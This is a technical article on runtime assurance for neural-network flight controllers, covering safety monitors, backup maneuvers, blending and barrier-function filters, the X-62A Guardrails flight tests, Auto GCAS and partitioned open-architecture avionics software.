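The method starts with a small region where safety is easy to prove, called the backup set. This set must be forward-invariant, meaning an aircraft that starts inside it stays inside while the backup controller is flying. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover as a drone can, so its backup set might consist of level circles above the floor.

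The safe set is larger. It contains every state from which the backup controller can reach the backup set within *T* seconds without breaking a limit on the way. Let *x* be the aircraft's state, meaning its position, attitude, load factor and so on. Let *m*(*x*) be its margin from the nearest limit, such as its height above the floor, and let *m*_b(*x*) be a similar margin that is positive inside the backup set. If *φ*(*τ*, *x*) is the state the aircraft would reach after flying the backup maneuver for *τ* seconds, then

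*h*(*x*) = the smaller of *m*_b(*φ*(*T*, *x*)) and the lowest value of *m*(*φ*(*τ*, *x*)) for *τ* from 0 to *T*

The state is safe if *h* is zero or more. In the dive example, *h* is the aircraft's height above the floor minus the height it will lose during the recovery.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe how a monitor applies this. At each step, it predicts where the network's command would put the aircraft one step later, then simulates the backup from that state. If every simulated point respects the limits and the last one lies in the backup set, the monitor passes the network's command through. Otherwise it uses the backup's command, which will work because the previous step already checked the backup from the present state. The simulation tests only separate moments, so engineers need closely spaced points or a little extra margin to cover the gaps.

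The choice of backup determines how much airspace the network can use. A level turn has a radius of *V*²/(*g*·tan *b*), where *b* is the bank angle. At 200 meters per second and 45 degrees of bank, the radius is 4.1 kilometers. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace, needs at least that distance to turn parallel to it. A 75-degree bank cuts this to 1.1 kilometers but requires 3.9 g.

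A safe set built this way is conservative. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the untrusted controller briefly enters a state from which the backup could not recover, then returns safely by itself. The monitor forbids this excursion because it is designed without any assumptions about the network's behavior. This limits what the network can do, but it also allows engineers to replace the network without reexamining the monitor.

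### Hard switching and blending

In ordinary Simplex, the backup's command replaces the network's completely, which is simple to verify but can be abrupt. The safety module that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A instead mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*)·desired + *λ*·backup, with *λ* = exp(−*β*·max(0, *h*))

"Desired" is the command from the pilot or network, and "backup" is the command the backup controller would give at the same moment. The weight *λ* is the backup's share of the result, from 0 to 1. *h* is the safety margin defined above, max(0, *h*) replaces any negative margin with zero, and exp is the exponential function. The positive constant *β* sets how close to the boundary the backup starts to have much effect.

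Suppose, for example, that *h* is in meters, *β* is 0.01 per meter, the network commands 0 g and the backup commands 5 g. At a margin of 300 meters, *λ* is 0.05 and the blended command is 0.25 g. At 100 meters, *λ* is 0.37 and the command is 1.8 g. At zero margin the backup has full control, so the aircraft stays in the safe set regardless of the network's output. With a larger *β*, the backup takes over later and more abruptly.

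The aircraft can oscillate when the two controllers keep opposing each other. The X-62A bobbed mildly near its altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them. The oscillation was worse in a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, in which the main controller commanded a fixed-wing aircraft to cross a geofence. Blending kept the aircraft inside, but *λ* jumped back and forth between 0 and 1 and made the aircraft rock from side to side.

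Blending also makes a learned controller harder to develop. After a hard switch, engineers know exactly when the network stopped controlling the aircraft. When commands are blended, the backup controller also affects the aircraft's motion, so engineers have to account for its contribution before they evaluate the network or retrain it on the flight data.

### Control barrier functions

An optimization-based filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the network wants. It usually relies on a control barrier function, which is a safety margin *h* for which some command can always satisfy

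*ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

*ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes, which depends on the state and the command. *α* increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The margin can therefore shrink quickly far from the limit, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. If *h* is height above the floor and *α*(*h*) is 0.2·*h* per second, the aircraft can descend at up to 100 meters per second when it is 500 meters above the floor, but only 10 meters per second when it is 50 meters above.

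At each step, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the allowed command *u* closest to the desired one. It minimizes ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖² subject to the inequality above. If the desired command already satisfies the inequality, it passes unchanged.

Finding a suitable *h* is difficult. Height above the floor does not work by itself because its rate of change depends on the current speed and pitch angle, and a load factor command affects that rate only later, by changing the pitch. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, compare ways to build functions that respond to the command directly. They found that the function had to be constructed carefully for a simulated aircraft to use acceleration, pitch and roll together.

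Their formal guarantee also assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. The guarantee is lost if commands are capped at the aircraft's real limits, or if the safety condition is relaxed so that the problem still has a solution. A diving fighter has a limited load factor available, so the assumption could fail when the guarantee is needed.

Using the simulated backup maneuver to define *h* restores the guarantee, because the filter can always choose the backup's command, which is within the limits. However, this requires heavy computation. For the eight-variable aircraft in van Wijk and colleagues' simulation, the filter had to solve 72 differential equations at each step and then a large optimization problem. They caution that certification requirements may rule out solving such problems in flight.

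Their alternative keeps the blending formula but calculates the smallest *λ* that meets the safety conditions. The calculation uses 24 equations and no optimization software, and it removed the rocking at the geofence. However, the same *λ* applies to every command, so the method cannot replace a dangerous pull without also changing a harmless roll.

### Black-box Simplex

The methods so far need a backup that engineers understand well enough to prove safe in some region. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops that requirement and checks specific commands at run time instead.

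The learned controller proposes one command, and an unverified backup controller adds further commands after it to form an escape plan. A trusted decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the aircraft stays within its limits throughout and can remain safe indefinitely afterward. If the module accepts the plan, the aircraft carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If the module rejects the plan or takes too long to check it, the aircraft follows the next command from the stored plan. The system always has a safe plan because it starts with one and replaces it only with another safe plan.

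Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s flying toward one another across a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks developed to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft used those networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the run-time check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The check enforced its limit precisely in simulation, but a margin of half a foot leaves no room for wind or sensor error.

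How to prove that a plan remains safe forever depends on the hazard. Here the module required each aircraft to end the plan nearly level, with the distances between aircraft having grown for the last several seconds. This is a reasonable argument that the aircraft will stay apart if they then fly straight, but it does not rule out hitting a mountain ahead.

Computing time is also a concern. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would take more than a quarter of a second for each second simulated, so a module that must decide every two seconds could simulate only about seven seconds ahead. Faster code or parallel processors would help. If a check is late, the aircraft just switches to its stored plan, but too many late checks would keep the network from controlling the aircraft.

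| Method | What happens near a limit | What engineers must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switching | The backup replaces the whole command | Monitor, backup and aircraft model | Abrupt takeovers |
| Blending | The backup's share grows gradually | Monitor, backup and aircraft model | Oscillation, and less freedom before the limit |
| Optimization-based filter | The command changes as little as the safety condition allows | Barrier function, aircraft model and optimization software | Heavy computation or weaker guarantees |
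| Black-box Simplex | A stored plan replaces a rejected command | Run-time check, aircraft model and first plan | Heavy computation, and proof that each plan ends safely |

Hard switching is the natural base for a network that changes often and flies with a safety pilot, because it leaves the least to verify. A team can add a smoother filter that acts first, so that the abrupt takeover happens only if the filter fails. On the X-62A, the safety trips served as the hard switch behind the blending module.

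### False trips and late trips

The monitor can trip falsely, taking control when the aircraft is in no danger, or trip too late for the backup to recover the aircraft. Moving the threshold to prevent one error makes the other more likely.

A late trip near the ground can kill the crew, but false trips can also endanger people. During development of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

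In a 1995 study described by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, the engineers also measured what pilots would accept. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers expressed the results as time available, the seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery that started with less than 1.5 seconds available was not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

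In the 45-degree dive at 200 meters per second, the aircraft descends 212 meters in 1.5 seconds. The 113-meter allowance for errors takes up about 0.8 seconds of that, so a monitor could cover those errors without bothering a pilot. If the errors required 300 meters, no threshold could do both, and the engineers would have to improve the sensors, make the dive gentler or accept false trips. A test team can accept more false trips when a network is flying because the network, unlike an annoyed pilot, cannot turn the monitor off.

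Some designs try to reduce unnecessary takeovers by making one of the controllers or the monitor more sophisticated. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller passes limited information to the untrusted one. Miller and colleagues trained the monitor by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving the untrusted controller in charge and a large penalty for breaking a limit. In simulation, it often increased that controller's use by more than 50 percent over monitors based on prediction, and it broke no limits in the scenarios they compared. But their mathematical guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. The monitors were also neural networks with about 530,000 to 2.1 million adjustable constants, so reviewing them would raise the same problem that a monitor is meant to solve for the untrusted controller.

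### Chattering

If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set, the network may steer it straight toward the limit again. The resulting rapid switching, called chattering, wears out actuators and jolts the crew, and every switch risks the kind of transient that NASA found in its F/A-18 tests.

One remedy is to use separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The backup might take over when *h* reaches zero and keep control until *h* exceeds 100 meters. Another is latching, in which the backup keeps control until a set condition is met. The F-16's ground collision system, for example, holds its maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Some systems require a manual reset, which uses flight time but lets the test team investigate why the network flew toward the limit before re-engaging it.

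### Conflicting limits

Singletary and colleagues combine several limits by taking the smallest of their margins. This works only if the margins are comparable, so engineers have to scale margins measured in different units, such as a hundred meters above the floor and ten seconds from a geofence. The backup maneuver must also respect all the limits at once. Singletary and colleagues use a level turn, which moves the aircraft away from a fence without changing its altitude.

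Tightening one limit can move the boundary for another. If the monitor is limited to 4 g to protect the crew, recovering from the 45-degree dive in the example takes 521 meters instead of 430. The monitor must therefore act 91 meters higher, even though the floor is the same.

Sometimes the best response to one hazard creates another, as when an aircraft near the ground would have to descend to avoid one just above it. An integrated system considers the two hazards together and chooses a maneuver that avoids both. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that this gives better solutions but greatly increases cost and lengthens the schedule. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture uses separate monitors and deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. For example, it might let the aircraft cross a geofence to avoid the ground and correct its position afterward.

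Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but the logic that chooses among them becomes harder to verify. F3269 requires the safety monitor to give the switch one unambiguous selection and leaves the method to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues say that how to choose among competing monitors needs more research.

### Hazards outside the monitored limits

A monitor protects only against hazards its designers built it to recognize. Singletary and colleagues left changes in airspeed out of their model, and the X-62A lost speed rapidly in some tests. They suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. The dive formula also assumes constant speed, so a monitor that uses it could allow a recovery that stays above the floor but leaves the aircraft too slow to maneuver.

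A correct recovery can also be dangerous at the wrong time. The F-16's ground collision system must not pull up during landing or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. It also has to detect failures in the equipment it relies on. If the navigation system reported the wrong attitude, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The monitor therefore has to check its own inputs and prevent the backup from engaging when a recovery would be dangerous.

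Other hazards are hard to express as limits. A network could stay within every altitude, speed and load limit while pursuing the wrong aircraft. If the test team cannot define a measurable sign of such an error, it has to restrict the test or rely on someone aboard to recognize it.

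## Testing the monitor and the recovery maneuver

Engineers first look for hazards that the monitor's designers missed. They then try to prove that the design works, search for failures in simulation, and deliberately fly the aircraft into its limits.

### Hazard analysis

An aircraft can crash even when every part works as intended. One computer may send a correct number in units that another doesn't expect, or a correct command half a second late. Engineers can look for such interactions using systems-theoretic process analysis, a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. They draw a diagram of every part of the system, including the people, and the signals that pass between them. For each signal, they ask what would happen if it came when it shouldn't, failed to come, came too early or too late, or lasted the wrong length of time.

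Hobbs and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A network would fly the X-62A, or a Learjet with similar equipment, into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. An optimization-based filter would correct the network's commands to prevent a collision or a geofence violation. The safety trips and the safety pilot would serve as backups. Among the unsafe interactions they found were these:

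| Unsafe interaction | Possible cause | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The filter corrects the network too late | The calculation takes too long, or the computers fall out of step | A common clock, and a calculation that finishes with time to spare |
| The aircraft carries out the wrong command | One part sends speed in feet per second and the next expects knots | Agreed units and data formats |
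| The filter has no safe command to give | Someone turns it off, then on again after the aircraft has crossed a limit | A check and a warning before it restarts |
| The test aircraft misjudges where the lead is | The lead's position and speed come from different moments | Measurements from the same time step |
| Nobody flies the aircraft | The display shows the experimental system in control after a safety trip | Fault checks on the display, and a contingency plan |

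The unit error could turn a command for 675 feet per second, which is 400 knots, into one for 675 knots. Most of these faults arise in the connections between parts, so a team could verify the monitor's logic perfectly and still miss them.

The analysis also led the team to add a check to the design. The crew may have to enter a new geofence during a flight as conditions on the test range change, and the system must first check whether the aircraft is far enough from the new boundary to avoid crossing it. After some debate, the team put this check in the crew's interface so that the crew would learn of a problem before the new values reached the filter.

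The filter does not account for some hazards, such as jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft's engine, which could make the test aircraft lose control. Hobbs and colleagues left this hazard to the safety pilot and to the network's training, which would discourage the network from flying within 50 feet of the path the lead aircraft had flown in the previous minute.

This kind of analysis lists dangers but does not estimate how likely each one is, and the list depends on who draws it up. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work. They left open how often the filter may miss a danger or correct a safe command, and how much margin it needs to avoid setting off the safety trips.

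### What NASA proved about Simplex

A mathematical proof can cover every case. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), by Slagel, White and colleagues, mainly at NASA's Langley Research Center, presents a proof of the Simplex pattern. The proof is written in PVS, a program that checks each logical step.

The proof uses three conditions. *S* is the safety property, such as staying inside a permitted area. *M* is the condition the monitor checks before it lets the untrusted controller continue. *G* describes the states from which the backup controller can safely take over. A developer who wants to use the result has to show that:

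1. *S* is true at the start, and so is either *M* or *G*.
2. If the aircraft is safe and passes the check, then whatever the untrusted controller does before the next check, *S* stays true, and either *M* or *G* is true at the end.
3. From any state where *G* is true, the backup controller keeps *S* true for as long as it flies.

*S* is therefore always true. If the system can also return control to the untrusted controller, the developer must show that *M* is true whenever it does.

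The untrusted controller can remain a black box. In the examples, the proof needs only an upper limit on the aircraft's speed, so engineers could replace the network without repeating the proof, as long as something else enforces the speed limit.

One example concerns two drones flying toward each other, perhaps along a street between tall buildings. If the other drone comes too close, the backup controller accelerates sideways until the two are a distance *D* apart. It must take over while the gap between them is still at least

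*D* + 2*V*max·(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

where *V*max is the top speed of each drone, *A* is the sideways acceleration and *τ* is the longest time between two checks. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by *D*. With *D* at 50 meters, a top speed of 20 meters per second, an acceleration of 4 meters per second squared and a check every half second, the gap is 270 meters. Checking only once a second raises it to 290.

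In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular area. The untrusted controller may fly in the inner part, and the backup turns the aircraft around in a ring outside it. The ring must be as wide as two turn radii plus the distance the aircraft can cover between checks. For the jet in the earlier turning example, at 200 meters per second and 45 degrees of bank, two turn radii are about 8.2 kilometers, and checking ten times a second adds 20 meters.

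The proof applies to a real aircraft only to the extent that this model matches it. In the circular example, the aircraft starts turning instantly and turns at a constant rate, with no wind. A real aircraft needs time to roll into the turn and keeps moving forward as it rolls. The proof also assumes that the monitor knows the aircraft's position and that the switch works. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system. An error in the flight code could still cause a failure even if PVS has proved the design correct, so the code needs its own tests.

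In an example with one drone following another, the team found during the proof that safety depended on a maximum time between checks, which they had to add as a condition. An ordinary test might have missed this if it happened to sample fast enough.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation tests can run the monitor's actual code with a more detailed model of the aircraft. The simplest approach is to try thousands of random situations, but this is not enough for a monitor that has to work every time, because it reveals little about rare failures. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

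Search algorithms deliberately look for conditions that make a system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes using them to test an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance controller. The algorithms vary the starting conditions to find a flight that drops below the minimum altitude. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to find likely failures of collision avoidance systems. Its simulator includes the aircraft, sensors and pilots' responses, and some encounters involve three aircraft flying toward the same point.

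A search that finds a failure gives engineers a specific case to fix, but finding none doesn't prove there are none. The algorithm may have missed a failure, or the simulator may be unable to reproduce it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses a simulator that updates each aircraft's motion once a second. In the earlier 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses 141 meters every second, so a one-second step would be far too coarse for testing a last-moment pull-up.

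Engineers can also test a monitor by giving it a bad network to supervise. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a network used camera images to find the runway's centerline for an aircraft on the ground. The team trained the network only on images taken in the morning, then tested it at four in the afternoon. Monitors independently estimated the aircraft's position using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the runway.

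Slowing down gave the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. A jet in flight cannot stop, so its recovery maneuver needs much more testing. Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network, as Simplex requires.

### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues flew a safety module called Guardrails on the X-62A, completing 14 test points in five flights between September 9 and 20, 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position. The module blended in a backup maneuver, which was a level 180-degree turn.

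In the load factor test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard enough on the stick to request much more than 4 g, but the module never passed on a command above the limit.

For altitude, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The floor was imaginary, so the aircraft could have crossed it without hitting anything. Starting just below 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot kept at least some control throughout. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the module quickly returned full control.

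In the geofence test, the aircraft first flew straight at the boundary, and the module banked it until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded hard rolls toward the fence for about 25 seconds, and the module reduced them to almost nothing.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence about five degrees nose-down so that the aircraft would reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. The module banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to stay above the floor. In another test, with all three kinds of limit active, it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. Level flight at that angle takes about 3.9 g, which leaves almost no margin under a 4 g limit for climbing away from the floor. A later test repeated such approaches to the limits for ten minutes.

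Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 points as successes. The altitude and geofence limits held, but the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in several tests. They did not say how large an overshoot would have counted as a failure.

### Why the load factor overshot

The overshoot came from the simplified model. In that model, the load factor changes at a rate of

(*commanded load factor* − *actual load factor*) / *τ*

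where *τ* is now a constant that describes how quickly the aircraft responds. As the actual value approaches the command, the change slows, so it can never go past the command. If this were true of the real aircraft, capping the command at 4 g would be enough. The real response is more complicated and can go beyond the command before it settles.

Singletary and colleagues accepted this to keep the design simple. They suggest setting the cap somewhat below the real limit, or using a better model and controlling the measured load factor itself. Exceeding the limit by a fraction of a g did no harm here because the aircraft can safely fly well above 4 g, but it would matter if a team set the limit close to what the airframe can withstand. No number of runs in a simulator built on the same model could have shown the problem.

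### Why the aircraft oscillated at the floor

The blending caused the oscillation. As the pilot pushed the aircraft down, the safety margin shrank and the backup controller's share of the command grew. The aircraft then rose, the margin recovered, and the backup's share fell. The pilot was still pushing, so the cycle repeated for about 50 seconds in the altitude test. The load factor also follows the command with a delay, so each correction presumably came too late to settle the aircraft.

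The same mechanism explains why the module began to act relatively far from the floor. In the earlier blending example, a 0 g command from a pilot or network and a 5 g command from the backup would balance at 1 g, with about 160 meters of margin left.

A sharper transition to the backup, or a stronger backup maneuver, would have reduced the oscillation. The team chose neither, because they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control near the limits. That choice makes less sense for a learned controller, which can't become uncomfortable or lose confidence. A test team could give the backup full control earlier and accept a more abrupt takeover.

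### What a human pilot leaves untested

Commands from a pilot and from a network may expose different errors in the aircraft model, although the mathematics behind the module makes only mild assumptions about the main command and in theory hardly depends on its source. A pilot moves the stick fairly smoothly, but a network can jump from one extreme to the other between two outputs. The load factor might overshoot further if the commands reversed that quickly.

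A pilot who feels the aircraft resist knows why, but a network trained without the module may treat the resistance as an error and issue stronger commands. A network trained with the module may learn to rely on it, because the module prevents the violations that training would otherwise penalize. Hobbs and colleagues planned to fly networks trained both ways, which would help separate these effects.

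The pilot's attacks were probably harsher in one respect than a network's behavior would be, because a well-trained network is unlikely to press against a fence for 25 seconds. But the pilot knew where the limits were and attacked them in ways the team had planned, so the tests may have missed combinations of speed and attitude that a network could reach.

There were also only 14 test points. If they had been random samples of normal flying, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent. The points were deliberately difficult, so this does not estimate the real rate, but it shows why flight tests cannot replace proof and simulation. Flight tests are mainly useful for checking the models that proof and simulation rely on, and these tests revealed an error in one of those models.

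Engineers can also test the monitor with a scripted controller, which can send sudden reversals or hold an extreme command for an exact time. They can then repeat the same commands after every change to the monitor. The Have Leash plan includes scripted tests of the filter as well as tests with a network, and the NF-15B team had earlier done something similar when it inserted hardovers.

### A collision-avoidance network with a monitor

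In 2021, Boeing demonstrated a learned controller for avoiding other aircraft on a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop, near Moses Lake in Washington State. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which trained on about a million simulated encounters in two dimensions. Connecting its output directly to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, so the network instead plans waypoints for the existing autopilot to follow.

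Collins Aerospace supplied the runtime assurance, which Cofer (2023) describes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. When the system detects a conflict with another aircraft, the network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and selects one.

This network is easier to monitor than one flying a dogfight. It outputs a route covering 400 seconds, so the monitor can check the route before the aircraft starts to turn. When a network sends stick commands many times a second, the monitor can check only the next command.

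In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time, but Osipychev and colleagues concluded that it needed a safety layer. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. A backup planner might not have avoided the conflict either, which would have left the monitor with no safe route to choose. The remedy for these cases is to detect the other aircraft earlier. The simulated aircraft also held its course, whereas a real pilot might turn the same way as the network.

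Cofer's team used Marabou, a formal analysis tool, to look for faults in the network itself. The network always turned its aircraft away, as intended, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, but it did not do so when the other aircraft was approaching and had reached the minimum distance. The analysis was practical because the network is small, with eight inputs and two hidden layers. Cofer considers networks that interpret camera images too complex for this kind of analysis at the highest levels of assurance.

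The demonstration also included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, but Cofer doesn't say which cases the team flew and which it only simulated. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper. Their accounts show that a learned planner has controlled the route of a full-size aircraft, but not how often the monitor rejected a good route or accepted a bad one in flight.

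### The service record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, has the longest record of automatic recovery in everyday service. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and Lockheed Martin worked on it for nearly three decades. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight tests on an F-16D began in 2009, and the system entered service about five years later.

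AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page is undated, and Hobbs and Li's 2023 count of 13 pilots is probably more recent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training maneuver and the system rolled the aircraft upright. No flight test could safely reproduce an unplanned dive with an unconscious pilot.

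AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to such crashes. The saves do not confirm the 98 percent figure. None of these accounts includes the number of crashes the system failed to prevent or of pull-ups that pilots did not need, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. AFRL says the system also relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. An error in either could affect its decision.

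A learned controller might need its monitor far more often than pilots need Auto GCAS, which has made thirteen saves in about nine years, or fewer than two a year across the whole fleet. If a recovery failed once in every thousand times an aircraft needed it, the fleet would have a failure about once in 700 years on average. A network that forced two recoveries on every flight would have one about every 500 flights.

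## Dividing the software so that one part can be replaced

A monitor that has passed every test still fails if another program overwrites its memory or keeps the processor busy when the monitor should be running. If the learned controller shares a computer with the monitor, engineers who replace the controller have to show that the new one can't do either of these things. Otherwise, they have to re-examine the evidence for every program on that computer.

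An open architecture lets engineers replace a controller without re-examining the whole aircraft only if it keeps programs separate in memory and processor time, defines exactly what passes between them, and rejects messages that break the definition.

### Keeping programs apart on one computer

Older aircraft had a separate box for each function, which kept the functions apart but took up space and added weight. Later designs moved many functions into a central computer. Even a minor code change there could affect safety-critical functions, so small additions often require recertification, according to Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen*.

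The usual way to separate software on an aircraft is with partitions, as defined in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. Each partition has a fixed area of memory and a fixed share of processor time. Hardware in the processor checks every read and write against a list of addresses the partition may use. If a faulty controller tries to write outside its area, the hardware blocks the write, and the operating system can restart that partition while the others keep running.

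To divide the processor's time, the operating system follows a schedule that engineers fix before flight and that repeats indefinitely. A 20-millisecond cycle would suit a network that issues 50 commands a second:

| Time in the cycle | Program running |
|---|---|
| 0–4 ms | Sensor input |
| 4–12 ms | Learned controller |
| 12–16 ms | Monitor |
| 16–18 ms | Command output |
| 18–20 ms | None (spare) |

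Suppose a replacement controller needs 9 milliseconds instead of 8. The operating system suspends it at the 12-millisecond mark and starts the monitor on time. The controller can't finish until the next cycle, so its command goes out 20 milliseconds late. The partition has protected the monitor, but the aircraft may fly worse. A larger network from another supplier could cause such an overrun, but retraining alone rarely does, because a network of the same size does the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are.

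All of this depends on the operating system, which must meet the assurance level of the most critical program it hosts. One candidate is seL4, a small operating system core with a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes drone mission software that runs on seL4 in several virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside the real one.

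### What the interface must define

A partition restricts what a program can touch, but the program still has to send commands to the rest of the aircraft. In the earlier X-62A example, the network sends a load factor and a roll rate. A published interface for those two commands might contain the following, with limits borrowed from the flights and simulations described earlier:

| | Load factor command | Roll rate command |
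|---|---|---|
| Unit | g | Degrees per second |
| Meaning | Lift divided by weight; 1 in level flight | Positive lowers the right wing |
| Rate | 50 per second | 50 per second |
| Valid range | 0.2 to 4 | −90 to 90 |
| Oldest usable message | 40 ms | 40 ms |

The definition of each signal matters as much as its units. Some engineers define load factor as zero in level flight, while others define it as 1. A controller using the first convention would send 1 to request a 2 g turn, and an aircraft using the second would produce half the lift the turn needs.

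The receiving program checks each message before using it and rejects any that is corrupted, too old, or contains values outside the range. It also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection, such as holding the last good command for two cycles and then giving control to the backup.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. A faulty calculation can produce a value called "not a number", and ordinary greater-than and less-than comparisons with that value are false. A check that rejects anything above 4 or below 0.2 therefore lets it through. The programmer has to write the check so that it accepts only values that are at least 0.2 and at most 4.

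A range check cannot catch a wrong value that falls within the allowed range. A check with a 500-knot limit would catch the unit error that Hobbs and colleagues considered, in which 675 feet per second becomes 675 knots. But it would miss a command of 250 meters per second read as 250 knots, which is about half the intended speed.

### Which standard governs which layer

Several standards carry the label "open architecture", and they apply to different layers of the system.

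| Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|
| ARINC 653 | How an operating system separates programs on one computer |
| FACE (Future Airborne Capability Environment) | How a program connects to the operating system and to other programs |
| OMS (Open Mission Systems) | How equipment and software services fit together into a mission system |
| UCI (Universal Command and Control Interface) | The messages that those services exchange |
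| A-GRA (Autonomy Government Reference Architecture) | The messages between the software that chooses what an aircraft does and the aircraft that carries it out |

The FACE standard, maintained by a consortium of US government agencies and companies, lets developers move a program to a different computer without rewriting it. It defines a small set of connections that a program may use and a data model that records what each value means, including its units. A FACE certificate shows that a program uses those connections correctly, but it is not evidence that the program flies an aircraft well.

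OMS works at a larger scale. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)* describes OMS as a common layer through which engineers connect replaceable hardware or software units. The Air Force has since made OMS part of the AMS GRA, its design for a whole set of mission computers and sensors. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force published the AMS GRA together with A-GRA in July 2026.

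*Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) lists more than a dozen aircraft types that use UCI, the message set associated with OMS, but reports that it has no common implementation. Programs add their own extensions to the shared standard, and other programs need translators to process them. Each translator adds software that can get a unit wrong or drop a field. The planned version 3.0 sets a core group of messages that every program must share.

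Suppliers can also read the same specification differently. The slides by Liu and Noble show how five companies' software for one communications system did on 14 tests against a common specification. The companies passed 9, 10, 13, 13 and 14 tests, but the last company reported its own score, which an outside laboratory was still checking. The tests covered only one of three groups of settings.

In A-GRA, as described in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer provides "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions, and another company can provide "mission autonomy" for tactics and tasks. A network that chooses routes and targets fits easily into mission autonomy, but a dogfighting network that commands load factor 50 times a second does some of both jobs. Engineers would have to assign it to one part or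 split it.

### The X-62A's open mission computer

On the X-62A, learned controllers run on a Lockheed Martin mission computer, the Enterprise Mission Computer version 2, or "Einstein Box". ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*, a company release, describes the computer as the central part of SACS, the system that passes a controller's commands toward the flight controls. Lockheed Martin's *X-62A-VISTA* advertises "plug and play" use of other companies' programs.

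The aircraft's first two flights under AI control support part of that promise. On December 9, 2022, one team's agent flew the aircraft, and less than two hours later another team's did. Breaking Defense reports that the person in the front seat loads the chosen agent from a tablet during the flight, then presses a button to start it. By December 16, the two teams had flown about 14 sorties in total.

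Both agents had been tested on the aircraft on the ground and were ready before those two hours began, and the Air Force had spent more than a year installing the new equipment. Nobody retrained or integrated anything during the interval. It is good evidence that the aircraft can change from one prepared controller to another between flights, but a developer arriving with new software needs much longer.

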